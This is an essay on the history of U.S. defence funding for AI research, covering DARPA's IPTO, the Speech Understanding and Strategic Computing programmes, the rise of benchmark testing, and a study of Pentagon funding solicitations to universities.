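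ARPA's director explained the change differently. He told Congress that section 203 only confirmed existing policy, because he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and turned the work towards defence where they could. If he was right, the tightening began before Mansfield acted. But Allan Blue, who helped to run IPTO in those years, remembered no concern with relevance before 1970, so the earlier review may have had little effect on computing. The social science project also suggests that ARPA still accepted work with quite distant military uses in 1970.

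### Closer scrutiny at IPTO

Lawrence Roberts, then IPTO's director, recalled that the office wrote its submissions to Congress on AI "so that the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". He said the work itself changed too, as the office took on more development relative to research so that it had a mixture it could defend.

Under Roberts, IPTO also set up a formal AI programme with its own subprogrammes, which gave AI its own line in the budget. Officials now had to justify it every year, whereas a critic in Congress would have had trouble finding it when it was just a share of Project MAC. The National Research Council reports that Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford lost little money, but that the office wanted more interim reports and more tangible results from them.

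One new line of research came partly from a military need. Robert Kahn joined the office in 1972 to run a programme that Congress eliminated almost immediately, so he turned to computer networks that used radio. The ARPANET ran over telephone lines, which could not reach armies on the move or ships at sea. Researchers in Hawaii had already shown, with ARPA's support, that computers could exchange blocks of data by radio. Kahn then had to connect radio and satellite networks to the ARPANET, although each worked differently. He and the computer scientist Vinton Cerf wrote TCP/IP, a common set of rules for passing data between the networks, and the internet still runs on it.

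Roland counts radio networking as a case where military needs helped drive the office's agenda, and the evidence for this is good. Unlike universities with fixed computers, the armed forces needed to connect mobile ones, and this led Kahn to a more general design than the ARPANET's. But engineers also had their own reasons to connect different networks, and Kahn was an expert on networks before he came to Washington.

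Robotics did worse. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill, who had no background in AI, wrote a sceptical survey of the field for a British research council and was particularly harsh about robots. The Pentagon set up a panel that raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money from robotics to work with a more direct military mission. This hurt SRI, which had built its AI programme around a mobile robot, Shakey. SRI had described its aim as building machines that could gather information "in a hostile environment", but by then officials wanted a closer link to a military task. Doubts about the science probably also mattered, though Saul Amarel, IPTO's last director, later insisted that Lighthill's report had no effect in the United States.

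### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier became director of DARPA in 1975. He was an electrical engineer from the electronics company RCA and had spent several years supervising research at the Pentagon. He joked that DARPA had become "NSF West", a second National Science Foundation across the Potomac River.

Heilmeier asked the same six questions of every proposal: what the limits of current practice were, what state the technology was in, what was new about the idea, how to measure success, what the milestones were, and how he would know that the researchers were making progress. None of the questions was about military use, but he demanded that too. A project with an obvious military use could still fail because nobody could say what it would achieve by a set date. Researchers who complained about military relevance may therefore have suffered as much from the deadlines.

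By Heilmeier's account, a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to "get the money to the good people and don't ask any questions". He replied that this was irresponsible. When he was told that AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied the material himself, and he often concluded that the work was too unfocused for DARPA to fund. He clashed with Licklider, who left IPTO that year. The office had great trouble finding a successor, and Heilmeier promoted Licklider's deputy, David Russell, an Army colonel with a doctorate in physics. AI researchers objected to Russell but learned to work with him.

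Basic research fell from about 60 per cent of IPTO's funding at the start of the 1970s to 42 per cent in fiscal 1980. Total funding hardly grew in Heilmeier's years, while prices rose fast. In an office with a steady budget of $40 million a year, that drop in share would cut basic research from about $24 million to less than $17 million, even before inflation.

Some of this may have been relabelling, but Heilmeier also started different kinds of projects. He backed a simulated Navy command centre, networked to others, that could run war games for the Pacific Fleet. IPTO had begun as a command-and-control office more than a dozen years earlier, and this was work the Navy would have recognised as command and control.

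Heilmeier cut AI funding, but he also paid for the development of computers designed to run LISP, the programming language John McCarthy had created for AI research. Kahn's networks did well because they worked and the armed forces wanted them. It probably also helped that Kahn and Heilmeier had been graduate students together at Princeton.

### The speech programme

The Speech Understanding Research programme shows how hard it is to separate these pressures. Roberts started it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, whose chairman, according to Roberts, thought computers could never understand human speech. Roberts wanted a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that could understand any speaker. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to aim for a 1,000-word vocabulary and a limited number of speakers, talking in a quiet room about a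 restricted subject. The office spent $3 million a year on the programme for five years and intended to fund it for five more.

In 1976 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two speech-understanding systems, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated another. SRI and SDC had built one together that nobody ever tested. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the targets and may have beaten them. It combined all the sentences it could accept into one large network of sounds, then looked for the path that best matched the recording. James Baker had introduced the statistical method behind this approach in an earlier program he wrote as a student at Carnegie Mellon.

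Even so, DARPA staff and the researchers argued about whether the programme had succeeded, because nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start. For example, the same system could pass if an examiner counted only the sentences it misunderstood, but fail if the examiner counted every misheard word. Some DARPA managers decided that the programme had missed its goals, and the agency did not fund the second five years.

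According to Roland, Heilmeier cut speech research drastically because it missed its benchmarks. Licklider thought that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device", and that many people felt the technology was not ready. Other observers blamed DARPA for imposing short-term goals on an immature field. All three explanations are about measurement and timing, and nobody seems to have argued that a computer that understood speech would be useless to the armed forces. DARPA's budget was also losing value to inflation, so even a small failure was a good reason to stop.

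The decision delayed government-funded speech research but did not end work in the field. IBM continued its own research, and Baker and his wife Janet, another Carnegie Mellon researcher, went to work there. They later founded Dragon Systems, whose 1997 dictation program developed from Carnegie Mellon's work under the DARPA programme. The agency resumed speech research in 1984 with many of the same laboratories, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed in advance how to run the tests.

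### Two plans for Strategic Computing

Kahn became director of IPTO in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. The budget had reached $82 million by 1982, but he wanted much more. He believed that computer chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that the United States needed to lead in them. The Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research. The main source on the programme is Roland's book, which DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished, so its author had less reason than most to please the agency.

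In September 1982 Kahn drafted a proposal for research on chips, computers and AI. He wanted to strengthen the research and then push the results out to industry. Better chips would make faster computers possible, and faster computers would run more capable AI programs. He drew the plan as a pyramid with machine intelligence at the top. Applications, to defence "or any other area", would come later. They already included an assistant for pilots, though Kahn thought it foolish to promise particular machines by particular dates.

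Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981 to 1985, thought Kahn's plan would never get through Congress in that form. Cooper had run a NASA research centre and wanted more of DARPA's money to go to industry. He saw that politicians would ask what commanders in the field would get for the money, and when. He therefore built the plan around three military systems: a planning tool to help Navy commanders manage battles, an electronic assistant to advise Air Force pilots, and a driverless vehicle to scout for the Army. The Good Science Project, a group that studies research funding, writes in its history of the projects that Kahn saw them as an attempt to run DARPA like NASA, with a few spectacular targets.

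In October 1981 Japan had announced a ten-year programme to build computers with human-like intelligence. Cooper came to believe that this was not much of a threat, but he also used it to win support from Congress. Kahn got his money largely because Cooper could justify the same research on both military and economic grounds.

The applications influenced the research, as its speech recognition targets show. One called for a computer to understand 10,000 words in an office, and another called for 500 words in a noisy place. The second made sense for a pilot but would have been an odd choice for a firm selling dictation machines. Yet the teams building the military systems could not tell the AI laboratories what to work on, even though Cooper had sold Congress an integrated plan. The managers of the basic technology did not report to the managers of the applications and could largely choose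 their own priorities.

### What the three projects delivered

The pilot's assistant relied mostly on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. A simple rule might be that if fuel stops flowing from one tank, the pilot should check a particular valve. The designers planned five such systems, for mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the situation around it, tactics, and communication with the pilot. In 1986 Lockheed received $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million to develop rival versions for different kinds of mission. Each company paid half of its own development costs because it hoped the work would help it win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

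In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evading an attack. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flying, which was acceptable because the planners had expected faster computers by the early 1990s. A second demonstration in November 1989 went well, and the Air Force then set out to prepare the system for real aircraft. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would never reach service, though Lockheed had learned a good deal about making several expert systems work together.

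The Navy's project was the closest to command and control and came nearest to everyday use. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system helped officers keep track of which ships were ready for duty and find a replacement when one dropped out. This was a more modest job than managing a battle. The office also hoped to let commanders question such systems in ordinary English, and by 1986 one language program had a vocabulary of about 4,500 words and looked ready to test at the headquarters.

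The Army's driverless vehicle attracted the most attention. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built and tested it near Denver, while university laboratories worked on the software that interpreted its camera images. In 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and it went faster in later years. But shadows and changes of light could cause errors, and the vehicle was still far from able to scout a battlefield when DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. Roland titles one part of his chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". The engineers had to show progress on fixed dates, which rewarded methods that worked on one familiar road over a more general solution to computer vision.

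DARPA's support for AI had a clearer military success with DART, a planning tool that helped the armed forces move troops and equipment to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991. A former DARPA director thought DART alone had justified everything the agency had spent on AI. A former director has an interest in saying so, but commanders did at least use DART in a war.

### Objections from computer scientists

According to Physics Today, the Mansfield Amendment left some researchers worried that if they described their "pure" work as militarily relevant to keep their funding, they would have to defend it to student protesters. Others welcomed the prospect of less military influence on universities. The AI researchers who confronted Heilmeier in the 1970s wanted Pentagon funding without having to answer questions about their work, while critics of Strategic Computing objected to the program's military purpose.

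Many of them belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began in Palo Alto, California, in the early 1980s among people who feared that computers were making nuclear war more likely. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had helped to build the ARPANET. In 1984 he published a critique of Strategic Computing with two other members, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman. They argued that battles are full of unforeseen events, and that a program which handles expected situations well may fail badly in unexpected ones. They concluded that the Pentagon was wrong to present AI as the answer to the confusion of war. Suchman was still studying the Pentagon's influence on research four decades later, as a co-author of the work on "mutual enlistment".

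Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and another prominent member, argued that a large military programme would influence which problems academics chose to study, even if nobody gave them orders. As a student at MIT, in a laboratory that ARPA supported, he had written a famous program that followed typed instructions about a set of toy blocks.

The group's technical warning holds up well. John McCarthy, who supported AI, also complained that expert systems were "brittle", meaning that a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. Companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s found the same problem, so it was not limited to war. The protest did not stop the programme, and the main AI laboratories took part in the work.

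### Separating the purpose from the money

Winograd's worry about the universities can be partly tested with the National Research Council's figures for DARPA's AI spending in five years of the programme. The table shows them in millions of dollars.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Basic research** | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| **Applied research** | 56 | 78 | 138 | 135.5 | 151 |
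| **Applied share of the total** | 72% | 70% | 77% | 75% | 81% |

Funding for applied research grew much faster, but funding for basic research also grew until 1987. Professors seeking money for basic AI research were therefore better off in 1987 than in 1984, even though the programme was supposed to produce military systems. In the 1970s, by contrast, closer attention to military relevance came with a flat budget, and basic research lost funding.

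The share of applied research rose both in the 1970s, when money was short, and in the 1980s, when it was plentiful. A shortage of money therefore cannot explain both shifts. The demand for visible military results probably explains them, though the 1970s figures cover all of IPTO's work and the 1980s figures cover only AI. The National Research Council also warns that budget labels such as "applied research" are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

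The purpose also affected who did the research. About 60 per cent of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors working on software or AI were established defence firms. This could reflect Cooper's wish to involve industry as much as a military agenda. He had brought the idea from NASA, which spent at least 80 per cent of its budget on contracts with companies.

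Overpromising is harder to attribute to the military purpose. DARPA wanted computers that could see, hear, speak and think like a person, and the programme never achieved that. AI researchers had been making bold predictions since the 1950s without Pentagon encouragement. But in 1962 Licklider could tell a military audience that AI might prove useful one day, and his office still got its money. Twenty years later Cooper had to promise specific machines by specific dates to win a much larger budget. The military purpose did not create the optimism, but it added deadlines, so people could call the work a failure when it missed them.

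Other failures had little to do with the programme's purpose. The programme helped to create a market for expensive LISP machines, which collapsed when ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems became good enough to replace them. In 1985 a law to reduce the federal deficit disrupted the programme's budget. DARPA also paid for research on gallium arsenide chips, which Roland points out resist radiation from a nuclear explosion better than silicon chips do. John Alic, who reviewed Roland's book in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* (2003), writes that most observers thought DARPA chose gallium arsenide because the Pentagon had awarded nearly all research on silicon chips to a rival programme. If Alic is right, the military argument disguised a choice made for bureaucratic reasons.

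Alic thinks it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, because its goals kept changing and nobody had a good way to measure them. Its managers tried at least eight times to impose a scheme for running it. By the early 1990s they had given up on machine intelligence and were working on very fast computers for problems such as weather forecasting, which they called "high performance computing". Roland says the goal had changed but the strategy and even the tactics stayed the same.

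## How defence-run tests changed the way AI research is done

In the 1970s DARPA staff could add a military justification to a research proposal without the researchers seeing it. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who pioneered expert systems, recalled that what his colleagues knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". DARPA staff found the researchers' own attempts at a military justification ridiculous, so they wrote the justifications themselves and sent them to the agency's front office. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson's 2024 history of AI research, quotes Feigenbaum's account.

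How a funder tests research affects the work more than how the funding was justified. When a funder scores every system on the same data, researchers have to build something that scores well, whatever their proposals said. DARPA began scoring speech research this way in the mid-1980s, and much of AI later adopted the practice.

### Why DARPA wanted a score

In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He complained that researchers built elaborate systems but nobody learned anything definite from them. Koch and Peterson think his criticism largely ended interest in funding speech and language research until 1986, apart from DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme, which had ended in an argument about how to score it.

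In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had never heard, and the most accurate would win the grant. Every team would have to explain its methods to the others. George Heilmeier had asked researchers one by one how he should measure their success, whereas Sears proposed to measure a whole field the same way.

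Koch and Peterson write that Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. According to a biographical note in AI Magazine (2020), he started at DARPA only in 1988, so other staff may have done more of the early work than the usual account suggests. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Wayne with restarting the funding by emphasising evaluation, and think that American agencies would not have paid for a programme without that emphasis in those years. That may be true of speech and translation, but it is not true of AI as a whole, because Strategic Computing was then spending heavily on expert systems, which its managers judged largely by demonstrations.

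Two speech recognition systems competed in 1987. Carnegie Mellon's followed rules that people had written about speech. Bolt, Beranek and Newman's used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another, then looks for the words that best explain a new recording. The statistical system won narrowly, and when DARPA invited five more teams the next year, the statistical approach won easily. John Makhoul, who helped to build the winning system, said that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". James Baker had already used them at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, but now they had beaten their critics' systems on the same recordings.

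### How the scoring works

DARPA called this arrangement the common task method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the four parts of its modern descendant, the benchmark: a problem, a standard dataset split into training and test data, a scoring method, and a public ranking. In DARPA's version, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, ran the tests, so neither the competitors nor DARPA scored the results.

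The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate. NIST's *ASR Metrics* gives the formula:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose an officer says "send two trucks to the old bridge before seven tonight", and the computer writes "send ten trucks to the bridge before seven o'clock tonight". It has substituted "ten" for "two", deleted "old" and inserted "o'clock". Three errors in a ten-word sentence give an error rate of 30 per cent. The wrong number of trucks counts as much as the harmless "o'clock". If a program adds enough extra words, its error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

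In 1995 a pilot speech-recognition test used recordings of a business programme on public radio, and the best system had a word error rate of 27 per cent. NIST then ran yearly tests on news broadcasts. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest rate fell from 16.2 per cent in 1997 to 13.5 per cent in 1998. The 1998 round also tested systems that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording. The best of these had an error rate of 16.1 per cent, about the same as the best system without a time limit a year earlier.

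The recordings differed between rounds, so part of the improvement could come from easier speech. In *Human Language Technology*, a speech at a DARPA conference in 2002, Wayne put error rates at 15 to 30 per cent for broadcasts and 25 to 50 per cent for conversations. These rates are higher than the 1998 result, but they cover a range of sources, while the 1998 result came from the best system on one test. He wanted to reach 5 to 10 per cent within five years. By comparison, NIST found an error rate of 10.3 per cent in the captions that people had typed for one collection of broadcasts.

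Because a computer can work out the score, nobody has to wait for an official test. Mark Liberman, a linguist who took part in the programmes, noticed that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They could change one detail of a program and keep the change if it lowered the score.

### Who chose the tasks

Wayne's descriptions show how the sponsor's needs shaped the tests. *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, Wayne's 1991 programme note, justified the research by the Defense Department's need for the technology. In a 1989 contest, programs read Navy messages and filled in a database form with the facts they found. The 1991 contest used news reports from the government service that monitored foreign broadcasts. DARPA was just starting to fund machine translation, and Wayne made devising a way to score it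 an important part of the first phase.

Some of the tasks were civilian. Programs that answered spoken questions were tested on queries about airline flights, which almost any researcher could understand and which didn't need to be classified. By 2002 the link to intelligence work was more direct. Wayne's programmes concentrated on English, Chinese and Arabic, and sped up the work on Arabic after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They translated foreign languages into English because analysts wanted to know what other people were saying, whereas a company selling software abroad would have had more use for translation out of English.

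AT&T joined the speech contests voluntarily, and by 2002 many groups without DARPA money were taking part. DARPA paid for the data and the scoring, but these groups paid for their own research. This suggests that researchers were not merely passing the sponsor's tests and otherwise working as before. NIST also consulted researchers when it designed the tests, and some competitors drafted scoring rules themselves. DARPA and the researchers seem to have enlisted each other's help, rather than the researchers simply obeying. The researchers helped write rules that they, and people who had never applied to DARPA, then had to follow.

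The military purpose may not have caused the change, since a civilian agency that had heard the same broken promises might also have asked for scores. The military purpose explains why the tests used Navy messages and Arabic, but the demand for scores probably came more from Pierce's complaint that speech researchers could not show what they had learned.

### The end of "patient money"

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, about how their field had changed. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023 and lasted about an hour each. Roughly seven in ten of the researchers worked in universities. The team began by asking each person to compare the field when they entered it with the field now. They then looked for recurring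 themes in the answers and checked them against citations and word use in the field's main archive of papers. Gururaja and another member of the team, David Widder, also worked on the study of "mutual enlistment".

The senior researchers remembered "patient money" from DARPA that did not require results. They had judged a program by whether it did something no machine had done before, in a community so small that everybody at a conference knew each other. They dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Researchers used the Penn Treebank, a collection of text released in 1993, to compare their programs year after year. One interviewee blamed Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, for making metrics a yearly condition of funding.

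These dates are at least a decade after Sears's proposal. Speech researchers faced the tests first, which may explain the gap. People may also remember when a habit became unavoidable better than when it began. Some interviewees gave explanations that did not involve DARPA. They said that newcomers from statistics and machine learning had brought their methods with them, or that the field had grown too large to run on personal reputation.

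The interviewees also disagreed about whether the change was good. Some regretted that funders had stopped supporting ideas that did badly in their first evaluations. Their main example was neural networks, which were out of favour until about 2011. Others said that comparing results had brought people together and helped the field drop methods that were elegant but did not work. The interviewees were mostly North American, and all had succeeded well enough to stay in the field. The sample leaves out people whose approach lost its funding and who left the field in 1995, and they would probably tell a different story.

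### From benchmarks to deep learning

Koch and Peterson go further and argue that benchmarks prepared the way for deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, which now dominates AI. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and NIST officials who introduced the tests. They also measured how often different methods appeared in 90,000 papers from 14 leading publication venues between 1993 and 2018.

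By one account, early AI researchers had no agreed way to settle an argument. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy could each think the other's approach hopeless for decades because they disagreed about what a good theory should do. Benchmarks made it unnecessary to settle that question, because they measured only how accurate a system's predictions were. Researchers could then make progress without deciding what intelligence was, but they had let an outside funder choose their problems and define success.

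Several methods did well under this system through the 1990s and 2000s. Reviewers and theorists still cared about other qualities, such as whether a program was simple or could learn from few examples. Papers often included a graph of accuracy against the amount of training data, so methods that needed less data got credit for it.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to identify objects in photographs, beating every rival by more than 10 percentage points. Its design closely resembled a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers where the older one had about 10,000. It learned from 1.3 million labelled pictures from ImageNet, using graphics chips made for video games. After 2013 papers on neural networks multiplied, while the number on other methods stayed flat. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a field organised around one method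 and one measure of success. Researchers who need a record score to publish do best by slightly improving the leading method.

Benchmarks cannot have narrowed the field by themselves, since research had stayed varied for about 25 years while they were in use. The narrowing also needed cheap computing power, huge collections of data and companies able to pay for both. Koch and Peterson accept this, and *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper making the same argument, describes how benchmarks and large networks strengthened each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so hard to interpret that researchers had little besides benchmarks to judge them by.

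Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees, however, blamed the same kind of test for keeping neural networks out of favour. Both claims can be right, because the tests measured what worked best with the data and computers of the day, and in 2000 that was usually something other than a neural network. DARPA's tests did not favour a particular method, but a method that would need another ten years to succeed got no credit.

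### Results that critics could check

The method's defenders can point to the contests of 1987 and 1988, where a respected approach lost to an unfashionable one on recordings that were new to both. Under the old system, the rule-writers could have gone on showing visitors their best examples. In AI Magazine, Liberman and Wayne credit ten DARPA programmes over 40 years with the transcription and translation technology that companies later put into popular products. They helped to run these programmes, so they are hardly neutral, but people do use the products. They also credit steady funding, larger collections of data and faster computers, so the fall in error rates can't show how much the tests alone contributed.

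Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked on document retrieval, was more guarded. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), she noted the claim that DARPA's evaluations had greatly improved performance, but warned that they rested on very strong assumptions. One obvious assumption behind word error rate is that every word matters equally. An analyst searching thousands of calls for a name might prefer a program that gets names right, even if it garbles everything else.

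### Benchmarks without DARPA

DARPA's authority and money made benchmarks normal, but it did not invent them. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they appeared in the late 1950s, almost vanished in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s. Others soon ran them without DARPA's help. In 1993 researchers at Bell Laboratories turned a NIST collection of handwritten digits into MNIST, which became one of the best-known tests in machine learning. Netflix and Yelp later paid for their own competitions. NIST also continued testing and started a new series of speech tests in 2017, but Kenneth Church, one of Wayne's admirers, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters".

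The habit of testing programs on shared data outlasted defence sponsorship, but researchers often dropped one of its safeguards. Wayne wanted programs tested on text they had never seen. Machine learning researchers later put their test data online, where anyone could test a program repeatedly to get a better score. That should have let people tune their programs to the test, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* treats the method's success despite this as a puzzle.

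Recent critics doubt that benchmark scores are as reliable as they look. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, argue that people often assemble benchmark data in arbitrary ways that miss much of the task. *Position* (2026), an essay on evaluation in machine learning, collects evidence that which method wins often depends on the choice of test. Scores also vary by chance. If the same program scores anywhere from 80 to 82 per cent depending on the random numbers that start its training, a rival's 82.5 on a single run is weak evidence of a better idea.

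Nearly all of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees thought benchmarks were increasingly inadequate, though many still thought them necessary. One said the immediate aim of a typical paper was "to get another 2%". Researchers spent about 20 years improving programs that label words by part of speech, but new models now leave little room for improvement on many tests within a few years or even months. Benchmarking has also spread to other sciences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes scientists using benchmark scores to support claims that the tests were never designed to support.

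## What the Pentagon asks university AI researchers for

A published call for proposals can affect what a professor decides to propose, whereas a benchmark affects research already agreed on. IPTO left few such calls from the 1960s, but the Defense Department now issues hundreds a year, and university computer scientists have good reason to read them.

In fiscal 2024, American universities spent $2.6 billion of federal money on research in computer and information science. The Defense Department supplied $1.15 billion of that, or 44 per cent, and the National Science Foundation $910 million, or 35 per cent. These figures come from *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, a table from NCSES, the government's centre for science statistics. In electrical engineering the defence share was 60 per cent. Across all fields it was only 16 per cent, because more than half the money came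 from the health department.

These shares cover all of computing and leave out money from companies, foundations and the universities themselves, so they aren't comparable with ARPA's share of early AI funding. But a computer scientist who dislikes a military call for proposals today has a civilian alternative that hardly existed in the 1960s.

### Reading 7,187 documents

Widder and colleagues studied funding solicitations to find out what the Defense Department wants from academics. They started with 46,175 from grants.gov, the US government's public listing, and kept the 9,292 that came from the department. They then removed everything except PDF files, since the rest were mostly budget forms, instructions and templates. That left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

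The team used three tools to decide which documents to read closely. A search engine found calls by keyword, date and agency. A second program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, which revealed the programmes that the department repeats. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes according to which words tend to occur together. The team also followed three basic research programmes over time. A search for "AI" in DARPA's calls gave 101 results from March 2010 to June 2023.

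This method can show that an official wrote a certain sentence in a certain year, but not how common such sentences were. The team acknowledge that they were not measuring proportions. From DARPA's calls, they chose ones that mention both AI and use in battle, so we can't use those examples to estimate how much of DARPA's AI research has a battlefield purpose. Calls also describe only what officials hope to fund, and the team say that a study of the contracts that followed would deepen their work.

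They openly oppose American militarism, and they thank Carnegie Mellon for the "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" that largely inspired the paper. The military has funded some of Gururaja's other research. The researchers published every document they cite, so anyone can check the quotations.

### What counts as basic research

The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship funds professors to do basic research on broad topics. The 2024 call invited "ambitious 'blue sky' research" in bold type. Its aims also included "future revolutionary new capabilities for DoD" and training students "for the defense workforce". The aim of new capabilities is routine, because the Pentagon's definition of basic research requires some bearing on national security. The training aim goes beyond that requirement, since it could affect where students work long after the grant ends.

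The Army Research Office asked historically Black colleges and universities for research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Officials said it "could be used" over a battlefield, for instance to help artillery find targets. They named a military use when they invited the research, whereas ARPA's staff in 1970 had to think up uses for projects already under way. Another basic research call, on connecting sensors and other devices in combat, offered a path to applied funding. A group could move from basic research to weapons-related work without looking for a new sponsor.

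Some calls barely separate the two categories. The Navy's research office asked for basic and applied AI work together. The Air Force's munitions directorate asked for ways to pass target information automatically from a sensor to a weapon. The Air Force request is some of the best evidence in the study that a sponsor can create a research topic, because it is hard to think of a civilian use for the work.

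Widder and colleagues extend their complaint about the label "basic" to universities' rules. Carnegie Mellon gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense Department. Its robotics engineers developed Crusher, an autonomous vehicle for the armed forces, but the university did not count this as weapons research because nobody there had put a weapon on the vehicle. The example shows how a university can define weapons research in a way that suits it. It is weaker evidence about individual professors, who may mention artillery in one paragraph of a proposal and then do the experiments they had already planned.

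### "One small problem"

Widder and colleagues noticed that officials often justify new research by praising an existing method, then pointing out a flaw that matters in military use. The team call this the "one small problem" caveat.

The Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative is a yearly programme for teams that cross several fields. In its 2011 call, officials asked for better game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, because the existing kind described "emotionless geniuses" instead of ordinary people. In the 2021 call, they praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go, but doubted whether it would work on "problems of practical interest".

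The formula makes an earlier investment look worthwhile and gives a reason for the next one. Licklider, a researcher, used something like it to explain the remaining problem to the Air Force in a 1958 talk. In these calls military officials explain the problem to researchers, though often in terms they learned from researchers.

Pentagon officials' view of deep learning changed quickly. In 2018 they wrote of its "crippling fragility" and suggested that it needed too much data to be used for controlling military systems. Several funding calls ruled out deep learning altogether. From about 2020 officials wrote as if its spread were inevitable, while still listing serious faults. A 2020 call cited "the success of autonomous cars on US roads", although such cars were still in limited trials. The same call noted that tiny changes in conditions could easily defeat deep learning.

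The Pentagon's turn to deep learning was less abrupt than Widder and colleagues suggest. They write that it thought deep learning wholly unsuitable until about 2020, but they also quote a 2017 funding call for deep learning to analyse networks. They object that officials gave no evidence in 2021 when they predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. Five years later, the prediction looks sound. DARPA's web page *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* mentions a competition in which AI systems found and patched real software vulnerabilities.

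### Who follows whom

Topics in the calls followed academic fashion. In the late 2000s many officials framed problems in terms of control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system such as an aircraft stable. Around 2012 they turned to big data and the study of networks, and later to AI. Their requests also became narrower. In 2011 they asked for ways to model deception and cope with imperfect information, while later calls named particular techniques.

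Even Minerva, the Pentagon's social science programme, used AI vocabulary. One revision of its 2013 call changed "belief formation", a subject that might interest any sociologist, to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm.

This looks like good evidence that the Pentagon follows researchers' lead. Koch and Peterson found that papers on neural networks multiplied after 2013, years before these calls described them enthusiastically. If the Pentagon had been choosing the field's methods, its doubts in 2017 and 2018 should have slowed that growth. But the calls in the study cover only part of the department's spending, and companies were also paying for deep learning.

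The same pattern can also mean that the Pentagon spreads a fashion to researchers who did not start it. In 2016 the neuroscience section of the Vannevar Bush call covered ways to help soldiers cope with lost sleep and too much information, and devices to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years most of the section was about using the brain as a source of ideas for AI, and the devices were meant to connect soldiers to AI systems. AI researchers could see this as the Pentagon following their agenda, but it also steered neuroscience, because people who studied recovery from brain injuries had lost a reason to apply.

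The team say that techniques entered the Pentagon's calls shortly after they became prominent among academics. Dates would help to settle who moved first, but the team mostly give examples, and some of them fit the claim poorly. One is a 2024 call about generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fake data and another tries to detect it. Researchers introduced these networks in 2014, so the Pentagon was either very late or had its own reason to remain interested.

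### Old command problems

DARPA repeatedly called for research on problems that SAGE's designers would have recognised. One was situational awareness, which means noticing what is happening around you, understanding it and predicting what will come next. SAGE's operators did this for aircraft shown on a screen.

In 2010 DARPA's Mind's Eye programme called for a "smart camera" that an unmanned vehicle could carry. The camera was supposed to recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, as well as objects. It would learn what was normal in a place and send a text message when something unusual happened. It would also infer that if a person carried a box into a building and came out without it, the box was still inside.

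A 2022 programme had similar aims but gave a human analyst a larger role. The computer would learn new concepts by working with the analyst on images, video and documents. Widder and colleagues read this as a possible admission that the earlier plan had been too ambitious. The programme is close to what Licklider wanted in 1960, with a person and a computer working out problems together.

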